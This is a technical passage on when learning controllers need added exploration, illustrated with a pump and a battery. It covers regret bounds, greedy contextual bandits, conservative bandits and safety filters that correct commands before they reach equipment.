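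A little input noise may not be enough, though. In one of their examples, the controller measures a weighted combination of two state variables, and the information decreases as the weight s on the second variable grows. With the optimal controller and no input noise, the information is about 18.6/s². Input noise with a standard deviation of 1, as large as the sensor noise, raises it only to 20.4/s², while a standard deviation of 10 raises it to 194/s². These figures were calculated from formulas for an artificial example, but they show why a reviewer should not assume that any visible input noise makes the data informative.

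Vignola and colleagues examine a system that is harder to learn about when the best controller uses smaller inputs. The input affects one state variable with known strength and another with unknown strength θ, between −0.05 and 0.05. At θ = 0 the best input is zero, so the best controller collects no information about θ. Just above and just below zero, the best inputs are small and have opposite signs. A learner that stays close to the best controller therefore uses inputs too small to show whether θ is positive or negative, but larger inputs make it perform worse.

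They prove that, for any algorithm, the worst-case regret over this family after T steps is at least

(0.00036 / (1 + r)) · √T − 2.4

where r is the weight on control effort. Even with r = 0, this bound is below zero until about 44 million steps, or 85 years at one decision a minute. A robot sending 30 commands a second would get there in 17 days. The bound describes how regret grows in the long run, and it cannot predict losses on slow equipment.

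*Controller Identifiability* (Liu, 2026) gives a general condition separating slow from fast regret growth for learners that start from a good approximate model, with uncertainty that shrinks as the planned running time T grows. When the best gain depends on the unknown parameters, worst-case regret can be kept to the order of log T if controller identifiability holds, but no algorithm does better than the order of √T if identifiability fails. For a year of one-minute decisions, log T is about 13 and √T is about 725, before multiplying by constants that depend on the system. A controller that never updates its initial gain also achieves the √T rate in this setting. Learning therefore does not improve the growth rate when identifiability fails, so there may be little reason to disturb the equipment for it.

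Sometimes no amount of exploration helps. Liu (2026), in *Expected Minimax Regret Rates for Adaptive LQG Control on Fixed Parameter Sets*, gives a system with two state variables, where the controller measures only the first, through a noisy sensor. The first variable affects the second with unknown strength θ. The second counts towards the cost, but neither it nor the inputs affect the measurement. The best input is −θ/4 times the measurement, so the controller needs θ but cannot learn it. Worst-case regret therefore grows in proportion to time, however much noise the controller adds. For the pump, this would correspond to a part that the cooling water heats or cools but that has no sensor, so the engineers would need to add one. Liu also proves that if the cost depends only on measured outputs and inputs, with known positive weights on both, regret can grow no faster than √T.

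Where exploration helps, random noise is a crude way to explore. *Optimistic Online LQR via Intrinsic Rewards* (2026) points out that random noise also probes directions that the optimal controller already explores. It proposes instead adding an exploration bonus to the cost when computing the gain, so that the controller favours informative behaviour.

A learning method can also stop exploring without anyone deciding that it should. Bhole and colleagues study updates that pick a new randomised policy while penalising its distance from the current one. When they repeat the update with a fixed penalty, the policy's randomness dies out. Slightly flattening the current policy's action distribution before each update keeps the randomness above a minimum that they can calculate. A designer who uses such a method should check whether the randomness fades automatically, since the controller may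 stop exploring well before its estimates are good.

### Why the convergence theorems set no date for stopping

The classical guarantee for Q-learning assumes that exploration never ends. Watkins and Dayan proved the standard version in 1992. The estimates converge to the true action values with probability 1 under these conditions:

- There are finitely many states and actions, and the controller stores a separate estimate for each pair.
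- The controller tries every action in every state infinitely often.
- The step sizes for each pair add up to infinity, while their squares add up to a finite number. A step size of 1/n on the nth update qualifies, but a constant 0.1 does not.
- Rewards are bounded, future rewards are discounted, and the system does not change over time.

These conditions concern the estimates, and a controller that always acted at random could satisfy them. For its behaviour to become optimal too, the controller must phase out random choices. Researchers call a schedule *greedy in the limit with infinite exploration* (GLIE) if under it every action gets infinitely many trials while the probability of a non-greedy choice goes to zero.

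One such schedule sets ε = 1/n on the nth visit to a state. With three pump speeds, the controller then picks low speed at random with probability 1/(3n). These probabilities add up to infinity, so the random trials never end, but they become rare. The controller makes about 4.8 random trials of low speed on average in the first million visits, which take almost two years if the pump is always in the same state. It averages fewer than one more in the next nine million visits. With ε = 1/n², it averages about 0.55 over the pump's entire life, and the guarantee no longer applies.

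The theorem does not help engineers choose when to stop exploring. Once they set the temperature to zero, each non-greedy action gets no more trials, so its total is finite and the condition fails whether they stop after an hour or after ten years. Nothing that happens in the first ten years affects whether the condition holds, because it depends only on the infinite time that follows. The estimates may be excellent on the day exploration stops, but showing that requires a bound on their error after a finite number of trials.

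On a live system, infinite exploration is also undesirable. If one low-speed minute in a thousand shuts down the machine, infinitely many low-speed trials will shut it down infinitely many times. *Runtime Safety Assurance Using Reinforcement Learning* describes exploration as the means of guaranteeing convergence, but its controller decides when a drone should cut its thrust and open a parachute, so each random deployment ends the flight. The researchers could train it only because they had a simulator that could restart every flight.

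Most industrial controllers do not satisfy the other conditions either. A controller that reads 50 sensors may never encounter exactly the same state twice, so it has to generalise from similar states, which the theorem for separate estimates does not cover. Designers often keep the step size constant so that the estimates can follow changes in the equipment, but then the estimates keep fluctuating with the latest rewards. If a pump's bearings wear, the true action values change, and trials from two years ago may no longer show which speed is best.

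## Systems on which a greedy controller learns enough without exploring

A greedy controller gets stuck when its own data cannot correct a wrong estimate, as with a decoy. On some systems, though, greedy action produces data that correct every error that affects the choice of action, so random trials only worsen performance. Whether a system is like this depends mostly on how much varies independently of the controller and how much the engineers already know.

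### Conditions that vary by themselves

Suppose the pump can run at medium or high speed, and the better choice depends on the load on the machine. Let x be the load relative to its usual level, spread evenly between −1 and 1. Each speed earns an unknown multiple of x, so the two do equally well at the usual load. Unless the two estimated multiples are exactly equal, the controller picks one speed whenever x is positive and the other whenever x is negative. Each speed runs for about half the minutes, at many different loads, so both estimates converge even if they start out badly wrong.

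Bastani, Bayati and Khosravi (2017), in *Mostly Exploration-Free Algorithms for Contextual Bandits*, proved a general version of this. In a contextual bandit, the controller observes a vector X of d measurements in each round and picks an action i. Its earlier actions do not influence X. The reward is X·βᵢ plus noise, where βᵢ is a list of unknown weights for that action, and a greedy learner estimates βᵢ by least squares from the rounds in which it took action i. *Covariate diversity* holds if there is a number λ₀ > 0 such that, for every vector u,

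smallest eigenvalue of E[ X Xᵀ · 1{X·u ≥ 0} ] ≥ λ₀

The term 1{X·u ≥ 0} is 1 when X·u is at least zero and 0 otherwise. If u is the difference between the estimated weights of two actions, the term selects the conditions under which the controller prefers the first action. The smallest eigenvalue measures how much those conditions vary in the direction where they vary least. Covariate diversity therefore means that the controller takes each action under conditions that vary in every direction, however wrong its estimates are. In the pump example, λ₀ is 1/6.

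For two actions, Bastani and colleagues proved that the greedy learner's expected regret grows no faster than log T, which is the best rate any algorithm can reach on this problem. The proof has four steps:

1. If no X is longer than x_max, each action has a probability of at least λ₀/x_max² in every round.
2. After t rounds, the smallest eigenvalue of each action's data matrix (the sum of X Xᵀ over the rounds in which the controller took it) is at least λ₀t/4, except with probability d·exp(−λ₀t/(40x_max²)).
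3. The errors in the estimated weights therefore shrink roughly as 1/√t.
4. An error of size e changes the action only when the two actions are within about e of each other, and the mistake then costs at most about e. If such close calls have a probability proportional to e, the expected loss in round t is of order e², or 1/t. These losses add up to log T.

The fourth step needs an extra assumption, the *margin condition*, that close calls are not unusually common. Without it, regret can grow as √T.

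### Why a constant term spoils the result

The pump example assumed that the speeds do equally well at the usual load, which is rarely true of real equipment. High speed normally uses more power at any load, which adds a constant to the difference between the speeds. Suppose high speed actually earns −0.2 + 0.6x more than medium, so that it is better when the load x is above one third, which happens a third of the time. If the controller estimates the difference as −0.5 + 0.3x, high speed looks worse at every load. The controller then never runs it, never corrects the estimate, and loses 0.067 a minute on average.

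In the formal condition, the constant adds an entry to X that always equals 1. If u is −1 in that entry and 0 elsewhere, X·u is negative in every round, so the matrix is zero and no positive λ₀ exists. Bastani and colleagues point out that their condition rules out such constants, which many standard models include.

The theorem also covers only two actions. With three, a greedy controller can fail to learn about one of them however much the load varies. Suppose its estimates for low, medium and high speed at load x are −x, 0.1x and x. Medium never looks best at any load other than zero, so its estimate stays the same even if it is wrong.

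A greedy learner may still succeed without covariate diversity. Bastani and colleagues derived a lower bound on its chance of success, which rises with less noise, fewer actions, and more initial samples of each action. They call the bound very conservative.

### Greedy until a test fails

Operators often cannot tell beforehand whether the condition holds, so Bastani and colleagues designed an algorithm called *Greedy-First*. It acts greedily, and after t₀ rounds it starts computing the smallest eigenvalue of each action's data matrix every round. If any eigenvalue falls below λ₀t/4, the algorithm switches permanently to a standard method with forced exploration. In the example with the constant term, the data matrix for high speed stops growing while the threshold keeps rising, so the algorithm eventually switches.

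Greedy-First keeps regret to the order of log T whether or not covariate diversity holds, under the usual assumptions of the standard method. With two actions and covariate diversity, the chance of an unnecessary switch is at most

(2d/C₁) · exp(−C₁t₀), where C₁ = λ₀/(40x_max²)

For the pump without the constant term, C₁ is 1/240, and a t₀ of 2,600 minutes (43 hours) keeps this chance below 1 percent. Operators rarely know λ₀, so Bastani and colleagues suggest estimating it from the first t₀ rounds as half the smallest eigenvalue divided by t₀.

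An action that is bad under all conditions also triggers the switch, because a good controller stops taking it. The operators can then explore the action or remove it permanently. On a live system, it seems wiser for the test to alert a person than to start random trials by itself.

Bastani and colleagues simulated 1,000 random problems with two actions and 10,000 rounds each. When covariate diversity held, the greedy learner had the lowest regret, and Greedy-First matched it without switching to an exploring algorithm. When they added a constant term, which breaks covariate diversity, the greedy learner's average regret grew in proportion to time and Greedy-First did best. Greedy-First switched in only 69 of the 1,000 runs, or 139 when the competing algorithms had wrong prior information. The greedy learner therefore did well in most runs, but its regret in the few failures was large enough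 to make its average poor.

They also replayed four sets of health records, with a reward of 1 for each correct classification or dose. The greedy learner did best or tied for best on three sets and got stuck on the fourth. One of the good results, on doses of the blood thinner warfarin, is suspect. Only a few patients needed the high dose, and the greedy learner never gave it to anyone. It still had the lowest regret, because every wrong dose counted as one mistake however harmful it was, and because the data ended before trying the high dose could have lowered total regret. A greedy controller could likewise do well on average with a pump that needs high speed only during heat waves, yet fail when a heat wave comes.

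### When the actions share their unknowns

Learning is easier if the result of one action carries information about the others. In *Greedy Algorithm Almost Dominates in Smoothed Contextual Bandits* (Raghavan, Slivkins and colleagues, 2020), all actions share the same unknown weights, as they would if the weights were physical properties of the machine. Each action has its own vector of features, to which a little random variation is added. The same action can be best in every round, which Bastani and colleagues' condition does not allow.

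With this variation, a greedy learner that updates in small batches has nearly the lowest regret of any algorithm on the same problem, averaged over the possible weights. Its regret is higher by a factor that grows only as a power of log T. The proof shows that the greedy learner's data are enough to simulate a run of any other algorithm that is shorter by a certain factor, so after enough rounds the greedy learner has at least as much information as the other algorithm had earlier. The guarantee weakens as the random variation gets smaller. Raghavan and colleagues note that with no varying features, a greedy learner choosing between two actions has a fixed chance of missing the better one, whatever the prior probabilities.

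Both results assume that an action does not affect the next set of conditions and that conditions are drawn independently. The load on the machine may come from outside, but the water temperature depends on how fast the pump ran a minute ago. Weather and load also persist from hour to hour. Eigenvalues computed from a plant's records will still reveal an action that the controller has neglected, but the theorem's guarantee does not apply to the plant.

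### Outside randomness and equipment that engineers already understand

Consider a battery that trades electricity. Yesterday's prices in three successive periods were 20, 60 and 90 euros per megawatt-hour. The controller bought one megawatt-hour at 20 and sold it at 60, earning 40. Selling at 90 would have earned 70, and the controller can work this out without ever having done it, because the price would have been 90 either way. (The example ignores storage losses.)

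*Is Pure Exploitation Sufficient in Exogenous MDPs with Linear Function Approximation?* (Liang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) studies systems of this kind. An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the standard model of states, actions and rewards. In an *exogenous* MDP, the state has an internal part that responds to the actions, such as the battery's charge, and an outside part that evolves independently of them, such as price, demand or weather. The engineers know the reward formula and exactly how the internal state follows from the action and the outside input. Only the probabilities of the outside inputs are unknown, and every day's record is equally informative about them, whatever the controller did.

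Such a system passes the test almost by construction. Any error that could change the action is an error in the outside probabilities, and no choice of action can hide it. Liang and colleagues use the name *pure exploitation learning* for methods that repeatedly fit a model or value function to the recorded inputs and then act greedily on it. The simplest version counts how often each outside input follows each other one and plans by dynamic programming as if the counted frequencies were exact. Over M episodes of H steps, with S possible outside inputs, its regret is at most about

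H² · S · √M

up to constants and logarithms. The number of internal states and actions does not appear in the bound.

Nobody observes the trajectory that the optimal policy would have followed, so Liang and colleagues construct it in their proof by applying that policy to the same outside inputs that the controller encountered. The difference in value then reduces to errors in the estimated probabilities, which shrink at the same rate whichever policy is running.

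The bound is too loose to predict performance on a plant. With 24 hourly decisions a day and five price levels, it comes to 2,880·√M after M days, leaving out constants and logarithms. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so regret can never exceed 24M, and the bound is no better than that until about day 14,400, or 39 years. In simulations, though, the greedy planner had lower regret than a version that explored by making optimistic assumptions. These used randomly generated problems with five internal states, five outside inputs, three actions and 250 episodes of five steps.

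Liang and colleagues also treat continuous internal states, using a value function linear in chosen features. Their greedy learner beat an optimistic one on a simulated storage problem at all three horizon lengths they tried. If the true value function does not fit the linear form, the bound gains a term proportional to the number of episodes. None of these experiments involved a physical plant.

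### What happens when the equipment is not fully known

Liang and colleagues prove that every pure exploitation method has regret that grows in proportion to time on some problem with an unknown reward or unknown internal dynamics. For an unknown reward, the proof needs only one state, one step and two actions, as in the two-setting pump. For unknown dynamics, each action leads at random to one of two end states with known rewards. The controller does not know the probabilities, so it again faces two actions with unknown average returns.

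This worst-case result shows that no greedy method works on every system with unknown dynamics, but it doesn't identify the systems on which greedy methods fail. Liang and colleagues' claim that exploration is unnecessary also requires that someone has already learned the dynamics, perhaps through tests that amounted to exploration.

Suppose the battery's round-trip efficiency, the share of stored energy it gives back, is 0.9, but the controller believes it is 0.8. Buying at 50 euros and selling at 60 then looks like a loss of 2 euros, so the controller does not trade. It misses a profit of 4 euros and learns nothing about the efficiency. If the true figure is 0.8 and the controller believes 0.9, it trades, and the meter readings soon reveal the error. When prices swing between 40 and 80 euros, the controller trades under either belief, and it corrects the error if it updates its efficiency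 estimate. How quickly a pessimistic error disappears therefore depends on how often large price swings occur.

The outside inputs also have to be independent of the controller. A small battery has no effect on the market price, but a very large one might. Cooling demand counts as an outside input only if the plant's operation does not change it.

### Linear control

In the linear pump model x′ = ax + bu + w, data collected with a fixed gain K determine only the sum a + bK. The test then reduces to controller identifiability, the condition from Vignola and colleagues that errors in a and b are harmless if they leave this sum unchanged.

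One way to meet this condition is to know b, since the controller can then calculate a from the sum. Engineers could measure b in a single commissioning test by changing the pump speed and recording how far the temperature moves. The greedy controller can then track changes in a without disturbing the system further. If a worn impeller later halves b, though, the controller will wrongly adjust its estimate of a.

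The other way is to put no penalty on control effort, so that the only aim is to hold the temperature steady. The best gain is then −a/b, which cancels the whole expected deviation. If the controller overestimates both a and b by the same factor, the data do not reveal the error, but the gain is still right because it depends only on the ratio. The data do reveal an error in the ratio. With true values a = b = 1 and estimates of 0.77 and 0.5, the controller picks K = −1.54 and expects no deviation to persist. In fact each deviation is −0.54 times the previous one, on average, so the water overshoots to the other side. Half an hour of one-minute measurements is usually enough to notice the difference. When effort carried a penalty, the same two estimates could go uncorrected for years.

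In theory, any cost on effort, however small, destroys identifiability in this example, but the resulting loss can be tiny. Suppose the cost is x² + 0.01u² instead of x² + u². If the controller's estimate of b is stuck at 0.5, half its true value, the cost under a self-confirming gain is less than 0.01 percent above the minimum. With x² + u², the same wrong estimate raised the cost by 5.6 percent. An engineer therefore has to check the size of the possible loss as well as whether the condition holds.

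With several state variables, dropping the effort cost is not enough. The engineers must also know the direction in which the inputs push the system, meaning which variables the inputs move and in what proportion. Vignola and colleagues illustrate this with a pole balanced on a moving cart, where the pole's length determines the direction and the learner does not need to know the motor's strength. In 100 simulations of 700,000 steps each, regret grew slowly when the learner knew the direction and visibly faster when it did not. Their √T lower bound holds even when effort is free, because the controller does not know the direction in the family of systems used to prove it.

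### A short warm-up with a way back

The algorithm that Vignola and colleagues analyse explores briefly at the start and never again:

1. During the warm-up, the controller applies a gain K₀ that the engineers know to be stable and adds random noise with the same variance as the system's own disturbances.
2. It then fits a model to all the data by least squares and applies the certainty-equivalent gain without noise.
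3. It repeats the fit at regular intervals, at most one warm-up length apart, using the new data as well.
4. It returns to K₀ permanently if the fitted model has no stabilising solution, if the computed gain is too large, or if the state leaves a set range. It checks the state at every step and the other two conditions at every fit.

If controller identifiability holds, expected regret after T steps is at most C·log²(5T), where C is an unknown constant that grows without limit as the true system approaches one on which identifiability fails. For a year of one-minute decisions, log²(5T) is about 218 and √T is about 725, but C matters as much as the difference between them.

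The warm-up can be short because it only has to make the estimates accurate enough for the computed gain to be stable, and ordinary operation then improves them. A bad warm-up can leave the controller on K₀ permanently, with regret proportional to T. The warm-up's length therefore grows as log T, which keeps the probability of this failure below 1/T² and its contribution to expected regret bounded.

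Even brief exploration can make control much worse while it lasts. In the pump example with a = b = 1, full weight on effort in the cost, and K₀ = −0.461, the exploration noise raises the average cost from 1.71 to 4.42 during the warm-up. The warm-up in the cart simulation took 2,000 steps, which is 100 seconds for the cart but would be 33 hours for the pump.

The fallback checks guard against instability but don't detect whether the learner is stuck. The false estimates 0.77 and 0.5 in the example with effort cost would pass every check, because they give a stable model, a moderate gain and well-behaved temperatures. Vignola and colleagues set the fallback's thresholds by hand, and no simulated run triggered them, so the simulations provide no evidence of how well the fallback works.

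The algorithm must be given T in advance, but a plant usually runs with no fixed end date. Vignola and colleagues expect that later work can remove this requirement. Identifiability depends on the true system, so engineers can be sure of it before learning begins only when prior knowledge guarantees it, for example when b has been measured. They cannot confirm it from the operating record either, because random disturbances make total cost fluctuate by an amount of order √T even under the best controller.

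### Controllers that learn to try things

A controller that always chooses the action with the highest estimated value can still explore if that value includes what the controller can do later with the information it gains. Rentschler and Roberts (2025), in *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, trained a language model, Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters, to estimate action values in tasks that repeat. In one task, the agent chose among three actions with unknown chances of reward, and in the other it crossed a small grid with holes to reach a goal. Each version of a task lasted for a random number of episodes, n on average, before the researchers drew a new one. The agent's memory was the most recent part of its record, measured in tokens (units of text). The training objective was reward alone, with no bonus for exploring.

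The table gives the agent's scores, on a scale where 0 is random action and 1 is an agent that knows the answer.

| Setting | Three-action task | Grid |
|---|---|---|
| n = 30, memory of 1,024 tokens | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| n = 3, memory of 1,024 tokens | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| n = 1, memory of 1,024 tokens | 0.04 | −0.05 |
| n = 30, memory of 256 tokens | 0.79 | 0.12 |
| n = 30, memory of 64 tokens | 0.55 | 0.00 |
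| n = 30, memory of 32 tokens | −0.05 | not tested |

At n = 30 in the three-action task, epsilon-greedy scored 0.50 and Thompson sampling, which chooses each action with the probability that it is best, scored 0.61. The agent lost its advantage over random action when tasks did not repeat or when its memory was too short. It needed a longer memory in the grid because episodes there are longer.

Rentschler and Roberts expected that the agent would also need to value rewards in later episodes. When they removed that incentive, the score on the grid fell to 0.41, but the agent still explored in the three-action task. Its choices looked random at first and became more consistent as evidence accumulated. They attribute this to the network reacting to small differences in a long and complicated record, which makes its greedy choices vary almost as if they were random.

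A temperature of zero therefore does not guarantee that an agent stops trying out actions on a live system. An agent of this kind might try all three speeds in its first minutes on a pump it has not run before, even though its code makes no random draws. The training data came from uniformly random actions in simulated tasks, and the researchers filled the agent's memory with random trials before each test. The method moves much of the exploration into a simulator, but the only safety limit on the exploration that remains on the real equipment is what the reward penalises.

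Memory is another limit. If each decision took three tokens, a memory of 1,024 tokens would hold less than six hours of one-minute decisions, so the agent would have to relearn each morning what it had learned the day before.

### Checking the conditions on a plant

| Condition for learning without added exploration | How to check it on a plant | What breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Outside conditions vary enough that each of two actions keeps looking best some of the time | From the records, compute the smallest eigenvalue of each action's data matrix and see whether it grows in proportion to time | A constant advantage for one action; a third action; conditions that matter but rarely occur |
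| Only outside inputs are unknown, and engineers know the equipment and the reward formula | Run recorded prices, demand or weather through the equipment model and compare its predictions with the meters; confirm that the inputs do not respond to the plant | Wear or ageing; effects missing from the model; a plant large enough to move the price |
| Linear control with a known effect of the input | Measure the effect with a step change at commissioning, and again after repairs or signs of wear | A change in the effect that nobody measures; operation outside the linear range |
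| Linear control with no cost on effort and a known direction of the input's effect | Read the cost formula, work out the direction from the plant's geometry, and warm up with noise under a trusted gain | A substantial cost on effort; an unknown direction; an input with almost no effect |
| An agent with memory, trained on many similar tasks that repeat | Test it on simulated plants that it did not train on, count its trial actions, and compare its memory with the time it needs to learn | A plant unlike the training tasks; changes that outpace its learning; too short a memory |

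## Exploring within safety limits

If a plant meets none of these conditions, its controller must sometimes try actions other than the one it rates highest. Engineers can still limit where these trials happen, how far they depart from normal operation and how much loss they may cause. They usually start with a simulator or a record of past operation, because the safest trials don't use the real equipment.

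### Learning before going live

No simulator matches the machine exactly, so *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) uses a bound on how far the machine's next state can differ from the simulator's prediction. Engineers train a cautious policy that respects the safety limit under every model within that bound. Suppose the simulator predicts 76 °C at low speed, the error may reach 5 °C, and the limit is 80 °C. The cautious policy then avoids low speed because the temperature could reach 81 °C, although low speed may be both safe and cheaper.

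Data recorded during operation can replace the simulator. Wendl and colleagues also trained a cautious policy on two million recorded steps of a simulated robot task, using a method that penalises the policy for going where there is little recorded data.

The variety of the records matters as much as their number. Ten years of logs from the linear pump model under a fixed gain may be no help in estimating the pump's effect b. Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, trained a small neural network to predict how an action changes a quantity such as temperature. When they repeated one randomly chosen action throughout each recorded episode, the network had smaller prediction errors than when they drew a new action at every step, but it was worse at keeping the controller within its limits. A low prediction error on logged data is therefore weak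 evidence that a model can predict the effects of new actions.

Pretraining takes no time on the plant, but its guarantees hold there only if the error band is right. The cautious policy can fail on the first day if engineers set the band too narrow, and they may find no policy that is safe under every model if they set it too wide.

### Staying near a trusted controller

Most plants already have a conventional controller that works. The learner can start from it and add only small changes to its commands, which sometimes gives a guarantee that needs very little knowledge. In the linear pump model with a gain of −0.461, a share 0.539 of each temperature deviation persists to the next minute. Suppose the learner may add at most v to the trusted command, in either direction. Whatever it does, the temperature then differs from what the trusted controller alone would have produced by at most

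b·v / (1 − 0.539)

With b = 1 and v = 0.5, that is 1.08 units, however long the learner runs. Engineers can measure the 0.539 during ordinary operation, so they otherwise need only an upper limit on b. They then check that the trusted controller leaves a margin of at least 1.08 units.

A learner confined to the band cannot find any improvement outside it. Staying close to a safe controller also gives little protection without a calculation of this kind. In *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition*, Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested a learner that adds its own command to a fixed safe controller's command. On a simulated quadrotor, it broke the safety limits 1,259 times on average, compared with 2,437 for a learner with no protection.

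### Limiting the total loss

Instead of restricting single actions, engineers can restrict how much the learner may lose in total compared with the trusted controller. Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, studied this for problems without states. Action 0 is the trusted one, with a known average reward μ₀, and the engineers choose a tolerance α. After every round t, the expected reward so far must satisfy

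μ(I₁) + μ(I₂) + … + μ(I_t) ≥ (1 − α) · μ₀ · t

where I_s is the action in round s and μ(i) is the true average reward of action i. With α = 0.1, the learner may never be more than 10 percent behind the trusted action.

The learner does not know the true averages, so their algorithm, Conservative UCB, works with confidence limits. After n trials of an action, its average reward is very likely within √(ψ/n) of the truth, where ψ = 2·ln(Kn³/δ), K is the number of untrusted actions and δ is the accepted chance that the limits are wrong. In each round the algorithm does the following:

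1. It proposes the action with the highest upper confidence limit, which favours actions that are good or little known.
2. It adds up the lower confidence limits of all the actions taken so far and of the proposed one. For the trusted action it uses μ₀ itself.
3. If the sum is at least (1 − α)·μ₀·t, it takes the proposed action. Otherwise it takes the trusted one.

Suppose the trusted pump setting earns 0.5 a minute and an untried setting would earn 0.7. With α = 0.1, each minute on the trusted setting adds 0.05 to the budget. A trial of an untested setting counts as earning 0, so it uses up 0.45, and the first trial comes after nine minutes. As results arrive, the lower limit on the new setting's average rises, and the earlier trials count for more. If that average stays at 0.7 and δ is 0.05, the algorithm spends about 740 of the first 950 minutes on the trusted setting and then never has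 to use it again. With α = 0.01, it spends nearly a week on the trusted setting before it can switch permanently.

Wu and colleagues prove that the inequality holds in every round with probability at least 1 − δ. Regret after n rounds is of order √(nKL) + KL/(αμ₀), where L is the value of ψ for n trials. The first term is the method's regret without the constraint, and the second is the extra regret the constraint adds. They also show that, up to logarithmic factors, no algorithm can avoid this extra regret in the worst case. Running the trusted action until the budget covers every possible later loss is much worse, because it multiplies the regret by about 1/(αμ₀). If μ₀ is unknown, the algorithm can estimate it as it runs, with almost the same regret.

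The main weakness is that the inequality limits lost reward, and a single damaging action can fit easily within the budget. The budget can also grow very large. If engineers start the count a year before the first trial, the budget reaches 26,280, enough for 40 days of trials that earn nothing. The proof doesn't prevent this, so capping the budget seems sensible on a live system.

The rule is harder to apply when conditions change or actions have lasting effects. *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (2016) extends it to rewards that depend on outside conditions by comparing the learner's reward with what the trusted policy would have earned under the same conditions. *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) covers systems with states, where returning to the trusted policy may not rebuild the budget at once. For example, a pump that has just overheated the water will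 earn little reward for several minutes even under the best control. It is impossible to guarantee that the learner will never do worse than the trusted policy on any run, because chance alone can make one run worse than another.

*Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits* (2020) includes a variant that checks the budget only at set checkpoints. The budget can go below zero between them, which may suit an operator who is responsible for monthly energy costs but not one who must stay within a limit every minute.

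### Correcting an action before it reaches the equipment

A temperature or pressure limit applies to every action, so a total does not protect it. A *safety filter* is a piece of software between the controller and the equipment that checks each command and changes it if necessary. The simplest version is the safety layer of Dalal and colleagues. Let a₀ be the command that the learner proposes, c the current value of the limited quantity, C its limit, and g the change in that quantity per unit of each command. The layer solves

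minimise ½‖a − a₀‖² subject to c + g·a ≤ C

which asks for the smallest change to the command that keeps the next value within the limit. When only one limit is in play, the answer is

a = a₀ − λg, with λ = max(0, (c + g·a₀ − C) / (g·g))

Suppose the learner controls the pump and a fan that cools the water. Each command is a number of points above or below the setting that would hold the temperature steady. One extra point of pump speed lowers the next reading by 0.04 °C, and one extra point of fan speed lowers it by 0.02 °C, so g = (−0.04, −0.02). The machine trips at 80 °C, the engineers set C to 79.5 to leave a margin, and the water is at 79.0. To save power, the learner proposes slowing the pump by 30 points and the fan by 5. That would raise the temperature by 1.3 °C to 80.3 °C, which is 0.8 °C above C. Since g·g = 0.002, λ = 0.8/0.002 = 400, and the layer adds 16 points to the pump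 and 8 to the fan.

| Command | Pump | Fan | Predicted temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed by the learner | −30 | −5 | 80.3 °C |
| Corrected by the safety layer, C = 79.5 | −14 | +3 | 79.5 °C |
| Corrected by a barrier function, κ = 0.2 | −8 | +6 | 79.2 °C |

The layer still lets the learner slow the pump, but only by about half the requested amount. It gives a one-point change in pump speed the same weight as a one-point change in fan speed, so engineers should scale the commands if changing one matters much more than changing the other.

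The last row uses a *control barrier function*, which also limits how fast the system may approach the boundary. Here h is the distance to the trip point, 80 °C minus the water temperature. The next h must be at least (1 − κ) times the current one, so with κ = 0.2 the water may close at most a fifth of the remaining distance each minute. At 70 °C it may warm by at most 2 °C, and at 79 °C by at most 0.2 °C. This condition replaces the fixed limit in the smallest-change problem, which is otherwise unchanged.

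Both corrections depend on an accurate g. If a hot day raises the pump's true effect to 0.06 °C per point, the safety layer's command leads to 79.8 °C, and the margin covers the error. At 0.08, the water reaches 80.06 °C and the machine trips. The formula also corrects for only one limit, the one that requires the largest λ. If a faster pump pushes the pipe pressure over its limit, the engineers need a general solver for several constraints, and there may be no command that satisfies them all.

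In simulations with four tasks and ten runs of each, Dalal and colleagues' controllers never broke a limit during training, and they learned faster than controllers without the layer. Penalties in the reward did not achieve this at any setting they tried. These results exclude the 1,000 episodes of random actions per task that they first ran to fit the model of g, which ended whenever the controller hit a limit. On real equipment, that data has to come from existing logs or gentler tests.

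Some safety filters assume that one action, or a few, can always keep the system within its limits. That assumption fails when, for example, water keeps heating for ten minutes after the pump slows, so a filter for such a system has to look further ahead. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) used a filter of this kind in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*. It simulates the proposed action followed by a fallback policy, and allows the action only if the simulated run reaches a state known to be safe. For their simulated car, that state was standing still, and the car broke no limits in five training runs on each of two tasks. A filter that used a neural network to estimate which states are safe reduced violations but did not eliminate them.

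*Shields* do the same job for systems with a manageable number of states and actions. Engineers calculate beforehand which actions in each state could lead to unsafe conditions, and the controller chooses only among the rest. For the three-speed pump, a shield might rule out low speed above 75 °C. Epsilon-greedy can still choose at random from the remaining speeds.

### Whether a filter can leave the learner stuck

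A filter may block the actions that would teach the learner most. Oh and colleagues prove that a perfect filter does no lasting harm to learning. Such a filter changes an action only if the action could take the system out of the largest set of states from which it can stay safe forever. The best safe policy is still available because safe actions pass through unchanged, and the learner can't do better than that policy because unsafe actions are replaced with safe ones. A learning method that would converge on an ordinary problem therefore also converges behind the filter, to a policy as good as the best safe one.

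The proof assumes that the system starts in a safe state and does not change over time. It covers only the long run, and the learner still has to explore among the actions that the filter allows. The result applies to the policy and the filter together. A learner trained behind a filter may keep proposing unsafe actions because the filter prevented them from having consequences, so engineers can't remove the filter when they set the temperature to zero.

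Real filters are usually stricter than the perfect one. If a filter keeps the pump above 50 percent speed and the best speed on a cool day is 40 percent, the learner never finds it. More data under the same filter does not help, because the filter prevents the trials that would show 40 percent to be safe. A greedy learner can likewise fail to collect the data that would correct its mistake. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains the filter itself with reinforcement learning to reduce this problem. The filter receives a reward of 1 for each safe step and a large penalty for leaving the safe set, and the training objective also penalises the size of its corrections. How well this works depends on how accurately the designers know the safe set.

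The learner can also get stuck because of how it records corrected actions. Suppose that in some state the filter replaces low speed with medium, which is worth 10.0. High speed is worth 10.2. The learner estimates high at 10.1 but wrongly estimates low at 10.5. If the software credits the result to medium, the action that ran, the estimate for low stays at 10.5. The learner then keeps proposing low, the filter keeps running medium, and the learner never tries high. If the software credits the result to low, the action the learner proposed, the estimate for low falls towards 10.0 and high becomes the greedy action. Oh and colleagues' theorem uses the second method, since it treats the filter as part of the equipment.

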